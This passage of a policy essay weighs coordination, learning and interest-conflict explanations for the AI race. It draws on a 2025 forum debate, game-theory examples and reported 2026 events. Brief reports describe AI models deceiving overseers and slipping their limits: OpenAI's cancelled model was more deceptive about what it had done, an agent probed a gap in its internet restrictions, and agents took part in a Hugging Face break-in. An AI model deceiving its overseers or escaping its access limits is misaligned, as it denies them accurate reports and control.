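| Confidential reporting by staff | None | Uncovers mistakes that managers may miss | Whether anyone acts on the reports |
| Peer inspection within the industry | Adds pressure if insurers and regulators support it | Spreads lessons between companies | Secrets that competitors won't share |
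| Public testing institutes and scientific panels | Can give rivals a common set of facts | Produce and review evidence | Enforcement |
| Penalty defaults | Make it costly for firms to stay silent together | Draw out what firms know | Firms outside the regulator's reach |
| Scenario response registry | Shows each party how others plan to respond | Finds gaps through drills | Companies that gain by doing nothing |

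## Which explanation fits what developers and governments have done

The choice among these measures depends on which failure is occurring. The clearest debate about this took place in May 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. One participant described what evidence would count against his view, and much of that evidence emerged in 2026.

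### An argument about who bears the risk

On 10 May 2025, Nate Sharpe posted *What if we just didn't build AGI* on the forum and described the race as a coordination problem. Matthew Barnett disagreed the next day.

1. An AI that destroyed the world would kill its own engineers and investors too. They can't push that harm onto outsiders, as a factory can with its waste.
2. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would reach most people whichever company got there first.
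3. Frontier developers have billions of dollars in shares that a catastrophe would make worthless.
4. Each developer therefore already weighs much of what matters to society. Developers that move fast do so because they rate the risk lower, or value the benefits more, than their critics do.

Barnett relied on a model from the economist Charles Jones's paper *The A.I. Dilemma*. In a simple version, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses when to stop, and then keeps the income it has gained. At the start, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year.

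- If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, society does best to continue for 40 years, at a 33% risk of extinction.
- If each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, society does best to stop after about four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%.

People who agree on all the facts about AI can therefore disagree widely about when to stop. But Jones's model has a single decision-maker for the whole of society and no rivals, so it can't show that rivals don't matter.

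Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, was the critic who pressed this point. He replied that much of what people race for goes only to whoever is ahead. A company whose models are a few months behind may have to sell at a loss while its competitors earn 50% margins, and states fear what a rival would do with overwhelming power. Leaders who expect to die if anyone's AI goes wrong may therefore accept a little more danger for a better chance of winning. Their rivals do the same, and the least worried of them raises the baseline risk for the others.

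Sharpe gave his own example, in which two people share a button. The first press has a 10% chance of killing them both, and pays whoever pressed it $1 million if they survive. Each further press is ten percentage points more dangerous than the last. Sharpe thought each person would want to press if they suspected the other might.

Whether they would press depends on something the example leaves out. Suppose each person can press once and values their own life at $10 million. Someone who presses alone has an expected gain of $900,000, from a 90% chance of $1 million, and an expected loss of $1 million, from a 10% chance of death. Pressing when the other person also presses is even worse, because it raises the chance of death from 10% to 28%, an expected loss of $1.8 million, for an expected gain of $720,000. So nobody presses, as Barnett would expect.

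Now suppose that anyone who holds back while the other presses also loses $2 million, perhaps because their company goes bankrupt. Pressing alone is still a bad bet, but now anyone who expects the other to press does better by pressing too. The loss from coming second makes the example a Stag Hunt, and much of the disagreement between Barnett and Shulman is about how large that loss is.

Barnett and Shulman agreed on more than it first seemed. Barnett accepted that AI would probably advance more slowly without competition, but doubted that the best pace for society was much slower than the current one. He added that politics can also slow AI too much, because officials get credit for the delay while everyone shares the losses. If he is right about the pace, there may be no failure to explain. Shulman accepted that most companies and governments would not want a permanent ban, even those that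 put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. However, he thought that most company leaders who really expect to build extremely powerful AI would take "a year or two" for safety testing and engineering if rivals were not pressing them, which is a prediction about the agreement test.

Sharpe conceded that he had been wrong to suggest everyone might privately agree that the race was madness. He proposed instead that the rewards give people strong reasons not to think too hard about the dangers. In that case, competition would be causing a learning failure. Barnett answered that people who want to slow AI down can fool themselves about its benefits just as easily.

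Barnett's test was whether developers supported measures that would slow everyone. He expected them to do so if they truly preferred collective restraint but felt unable to hold back alone, even as they moved as fast as they could in the meantime. He knew of no developers lobbying for such measures in 2025.

### What developers asked for in 2026

The lobbying began about a year later. In June 2026, Amodei called for the government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing. The signatories asked only for the means to slow down later. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is close to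 a textbook description of a coordination failure. Among them were OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary.

Amodei went further on 12 September, when he published his three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He specified that pacing did not mean halting training.

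The heads of Amodei's main competitors backed him almost immediately. Elon Musk's full reply, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, was "Dario is right." Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and said it had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path, though the details still needed work, and connected it to Google DeepMind's own proposal for an industry standards body. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated that he agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In 2025, Barnett had named Nadella as an example of a conventional chief executive who cared about profits and market share rather than who controls the future.

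In November, Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles. Three of them (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) would mainly produce information. The other two (a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally) would restrain developers. Amodei still called a complete stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, which fits Shulman's concession that even very worried leaders would not want a permanent ban.

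METR's November findings showed that Anthropic was speeding up while asking everyone to slow down, which also fulfilled the other half of Barnett's prediction.

The evidence from 2026 favours the coordination explanation by Barnett's own standard, at least for the heads of the leading companies. But voicing support carries little risk, and nobody has yet offered these companies a binding limit to accept or refuse. Some did take a risk by holding safety talks without antitrust protection, and consumers sued them for it. The test also can't distinguish a frightened company from one that wants the government to hold back its competitors, because both would ask for rules that bind everyone.

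### What changed after 2023

Amodei has not always wanted to slow down. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause on the most powerful models, and he still thinks the idea made little sense then. He questions what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He says studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks studying current models would be a good use of extra time.

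Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. According to a University of Cambridge paper described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), the share of Anthropic's research and development that its AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

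By the agreement test, Amodei did not face a coordination failure in 2023, because he would have seen little use for a binding pause even if every rival had offered him one. He later changed his mind, partly about the danger and partly about whether more time would help, which many race models assume.

In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, joint pacing was worthwhile once racing carried a hazard of 5% a year. If safety research made no progress, pacing would mean standing still, and the hazard would have to reach 10%. Someone who discovers that safety research has become productive may therefore come to favor a joint slowdown even if their estimate of the danger has not changed.

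So the main requests for coordination came after a change in beliefs, though not all the evidence fits that order. In January, Amodei and Hassabis had both said they would favour a pause if everyone joined it, and in February Anthropic had named its competitors as a reason for dropping its own pledge to pause. The employees cited the automation of AI research, not the break-in, as the reason for their statement. But thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* in August that many people had become far more alarmed as they learned what OpenAI's agents had done.

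The order of events also doesn't prove that new beliefs caused the requests. The break-in made it easier for company leaders to say in public what some of them already thought, and politicians were more willing to listen.

Most developers that recognised the danger asked for their rivals to slow down too before they would do so themselves. If ignorance had been the whole problem, they would have slowed down whatever their rivals did. This resembles the mixed version of the two-firm case, where learning the true risk was not enough. Fixing part of the learning failure seems to have exposed a coordination failure that had not mattered much before.

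### What companies did alone

OpenAI is the main exception. On 18 August, it announced that it had deliberately slowed down. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, the company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its safety policy. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, tightened the security of its research systems and expanded its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

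More delays followed.

- In early September, OpenAI postponed the launch of Astra to strengthen its safeguards, as Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports.
- Later that month, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had performed worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment. It was also more deceptive about what it had done.
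- OpenAI also paused training on its most capable models after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts two pauses in three months.

Altman also said that he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

The learning explanation fits these events well, while a simple Prisoner's Dilemma does not predict any of them. OpenAI learned something alarming about its own models and changed course without a treaty, a new law or a promise from any competitor. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts the August decision with Meta's behaviour in its headline, so OpenAI does not seem to have waited for the whole industry to join it.

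But in other models of a race, including Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader can slow down alone when the hazard is high. Self-interest could also explain the cancelled release. An AI model that misleads its users is a worse and more dangerous product, and a company that released it after it failed the company's own tests would have trouble defending itself in court.

The size of OpenAI's steps is more informative than the fact that it took them. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and this is almost exactly the delay that Shulman had said such leaders would choose if they had no competitors. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, which is 2% to 4% of that. The comparison is a little unfair, because the largest training run stopped for longer and because OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, may want different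 things. Still, the difference between the delay a company accepts alone and the delay it would accept together with its rivals is a reasonable measure of the coordination failure, and here it appears to be large.

Each company could provide a better measure by telling a trusted evaluator how long it would delay its next model if it acted alone, and how long if every competitor also delayed. If the two answers were close, the company would have little need for an agreement, even if it often asked for one.

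### Why Washington refused and Beijing objected

A national law could bind every American developer at once, so a coordination failure among companies can't by itself explain why the government did not act when the companies asked it to.

President Trump gave more than one reason for his refusal. On 13 September, he said that critics of AI were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). The next day he said the idea that AI would take over was a hoax. Someone who believes this sees no danger that an agreement could remove, so his refusal looks like a dispute over evidence. He also said several times that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United States was ahead. According to IANS, he added at the signing of the White House Accord that there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place.

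These beliefs reinforce each other. In the earlier example, where two sides disagreed about the danger, the less worried side refused a treaty only when it also expected to win. A president who doubts the danger and expects to win has both reasons to refuse. He may be wrong about the risk, but better verification would not change his decision.

Others in Washington gave reasons that sounded more like a coordination failure. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted that AI needed some guardrails but opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Bessent had also rejected a pause, arguing that China would not pause. A binding agreement with China would answer that objection, though either man might still oppose a slowdown.

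Shulman had described how the two failures could combine in governments. He argued that the American and Chinese governments have the power to stop their own companies from building AI that might overthrow them, but that they would need to be much more convinced of the danger to use that power while a foreign rival was racing. This is the same hysteresis trap that labs face, because a government could find even quite good evidence insufficient. More evidence would help, as would an agreement that reduced how much was needed.

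Trump's position also changed in practice. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and on 29 September he signed the Accord. Since the Accord does not limit the speed of development, he could sign it and still think the United States had to win.

China objected mainly to Amodei's terms. He had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the world, and asked the United States to keep its restrictions on advanced chips. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* explains that the restrictions were meant to let American companies slow down without losing their lead. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global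 AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

Neither response rejected cooperation. Guo said everyone should work together on AI, and later that month the two governments agreed to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Chinese officials warn about the dangers of AI, but not always about the same ones. A top security official wrote in September that "certain nations" were using their advantage to hold back innovation elsewhere. Proof that American models sometimes escape control would not reassure an official whose main fear is American dominance.

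Assurance alone would not satisfy Beijing either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint slowdown makes two countries safer, which is worth 20 to each. It also preserves the leader's advantage, which is worth 30 to the leader and minus 30 to the laggard. The leader gains 50 from the deal and the laggard loses 10. The laggard will refuse even if it trusts the leader completely and accepts everything scientists say about the danger. The leader could change the laggard's mind by offering concessions worth between 10 and 50, such as access to chips.

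### Winners and losers

In this example, both sides know the facts and could keep a promise, but they want different things. Some people think conflicting interests explain most of AI politics, including the companies' requests for restraint.

David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser, has made the best-known version of this charge. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Rachyl Jones, 2025, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). Companies engage in regulatory capture when they shape rules to serve themselves, for example by supporting requirements that new competitors can't afford. After Amodei's essay, Sacks told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they were hardly acting from pure altruism, since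 a damaging cyberattack could expose them to enormous lawsuits.

Companies' fear of lawsuits doesn't rule out a coordination failure, which requires only that all parties prefer mutual restraint, whatever their motives. Liability for a catastrophe gives a company a selfish reason to be careful, but the company may still lose customers if it is careful alone, and then it will want its rivals to slow down as well.

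Regulatory capture is a more serious rival explanation because it predicts that a company seeking protection should favour rules that are easy for it to meet but hard for newcomers. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the main proposals in Congress, which suits a company that would have to obey it. But weak rules do little to keep out new competitors, and the original FRONTIER Act would have applied only to the biggest spenders on AI. OpenAI also gave up an October launch, which was a sacrifice whether or not any regulation followed.

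Trump was suspicious of the AI industry's requests for regulation, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. But in a coordination failure, a rule that binds every company can leave them all better off, even though a company would be foolish to ask for a rule that ruined it alone.

Positions on AI often match people's business interests. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that developers use to train their models, dismisses the risks as overblown and opposes the export restrictions that Amodei supports. Amodei's version of pacing would preserve the American lead, and by his own account developers would lose no commercial advantage. This doesn't prove that either is insincere, because people tend to choose work that fits their beliefs, and years in a business can also shape what they believe.

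Political scientists have had a similar argument about climate change. Most treated it as a collective action problem in which each country wants the others to cut emissions. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that the evidence for this view is thin. If fear of free-riding drove governments, they would hold back when others did nothing and act once a treaty protected them. Aklin and Mildenberger find that governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and whether or not such a treaty was in force. They think the main conflict is within countries, between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, and that policy depends on which side has more power.

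Applied to AI, this argument would shift attention from Beijing to the groups within the United States that stand to gain or lose. Johnson warned against rushed rules, while Representative Ro Khanna called for a full pause on self-improving AI. Rivalry with China can't explain that difference, because both men face the same rivalry. Different beliefs could, and so could different voters and donors. New data centres have become an election issue because of their effects on farmland, water and electricity bills, and Trump kept supporting them while candidates in both parties backed away.

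If conflicting interests are the main obstacle, neither inspectors nor scientific panels will achieve much by themselves. Supporters of restraint would have to build a coalition strong enough to win votes, or offer the losers something in return for accepting it. They could compensate regions that lose investment, for instance, or let smaller developers use shared testing facilities. Internationally, the United States might have to give up part of its advantage in chips.

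The explanation fits some dangers better than others. Job losses, electricity bills and market share create winners and losers almost automatically. Barnett pointed out that a catastrophe that kills everyone has no winners. People could therefore oppose precautions against it out of self-interest only if they doubted the danger, gave little weight to the future or expected someone else to cause it anyway. The first of those reasons is a problem of learning, and the last is a problem of coordination.

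### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Aklin and Mildenberger warn that the same policy record can fit both the collective action view and their own. The AI record has this problem too, because a refusal to slow down could come from fear of rivals, doubt about the danger or a wish to win. Events are most informative when one of these changes while the others stay the same.

The new Congress may provide a test in January. If Democratic majorities pass limits on the pace of development while Chinese developers do not slow down, fear of China will look less important than it did in September. To tell whether beliefs or interests had changed, researchers would also need to know whether the deciding votes came from members who had changed their view of the risk or from newly elected members.

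| Observation | If coordination is the main obstacle | If learning is the main obstacle | If conflicting interests are the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer finds that its own model is dangerous while its rivals carry on | It delays briefly, and for much longer if the others join | It delays until it has fixed the problem | It delays if the danger threatens its sales or exposes it to lawsuits |
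| Governments and companies accept the same strong evidence of danger, but have no agreement | They express more alarm and ask for joint limits, but hardly slow down | They slow down | Those who would lose from a slowdown still oppose it |
| Inspectors can suddenly verify a slowdown, but nobody has new evidence about the danger | Most parties agree to one | Those who doubt the danger still refuse | Those who expect to win still refuse |
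| China verifiably slows down first | The United States slows down too, if penalties or trust make a deal hold | American policy changes little unless China's reasons persuade people | The United States uses the chance to extend its lead |
| Washington offers to ease chip controls in return for a joint slowdown | The offer helps little unless it makes promises easier to believe | The offer makes little difference to those who doubt the danger | China becomes much more willing to agree |
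| Congress proposes strict limits that bind only the largest developers | They support the limits if all their serious rivals must obey too | Support depends on how dangerous each thinks AI is | They oppose the limits and prefer rules that also burden newcomers |
| Control of Congress changes, but China's conduct and the evidence do not | Policy on pace changes little | Policy changes only if the new members read the evidence differently | Policy moves towards what the winners' voters and donors want |
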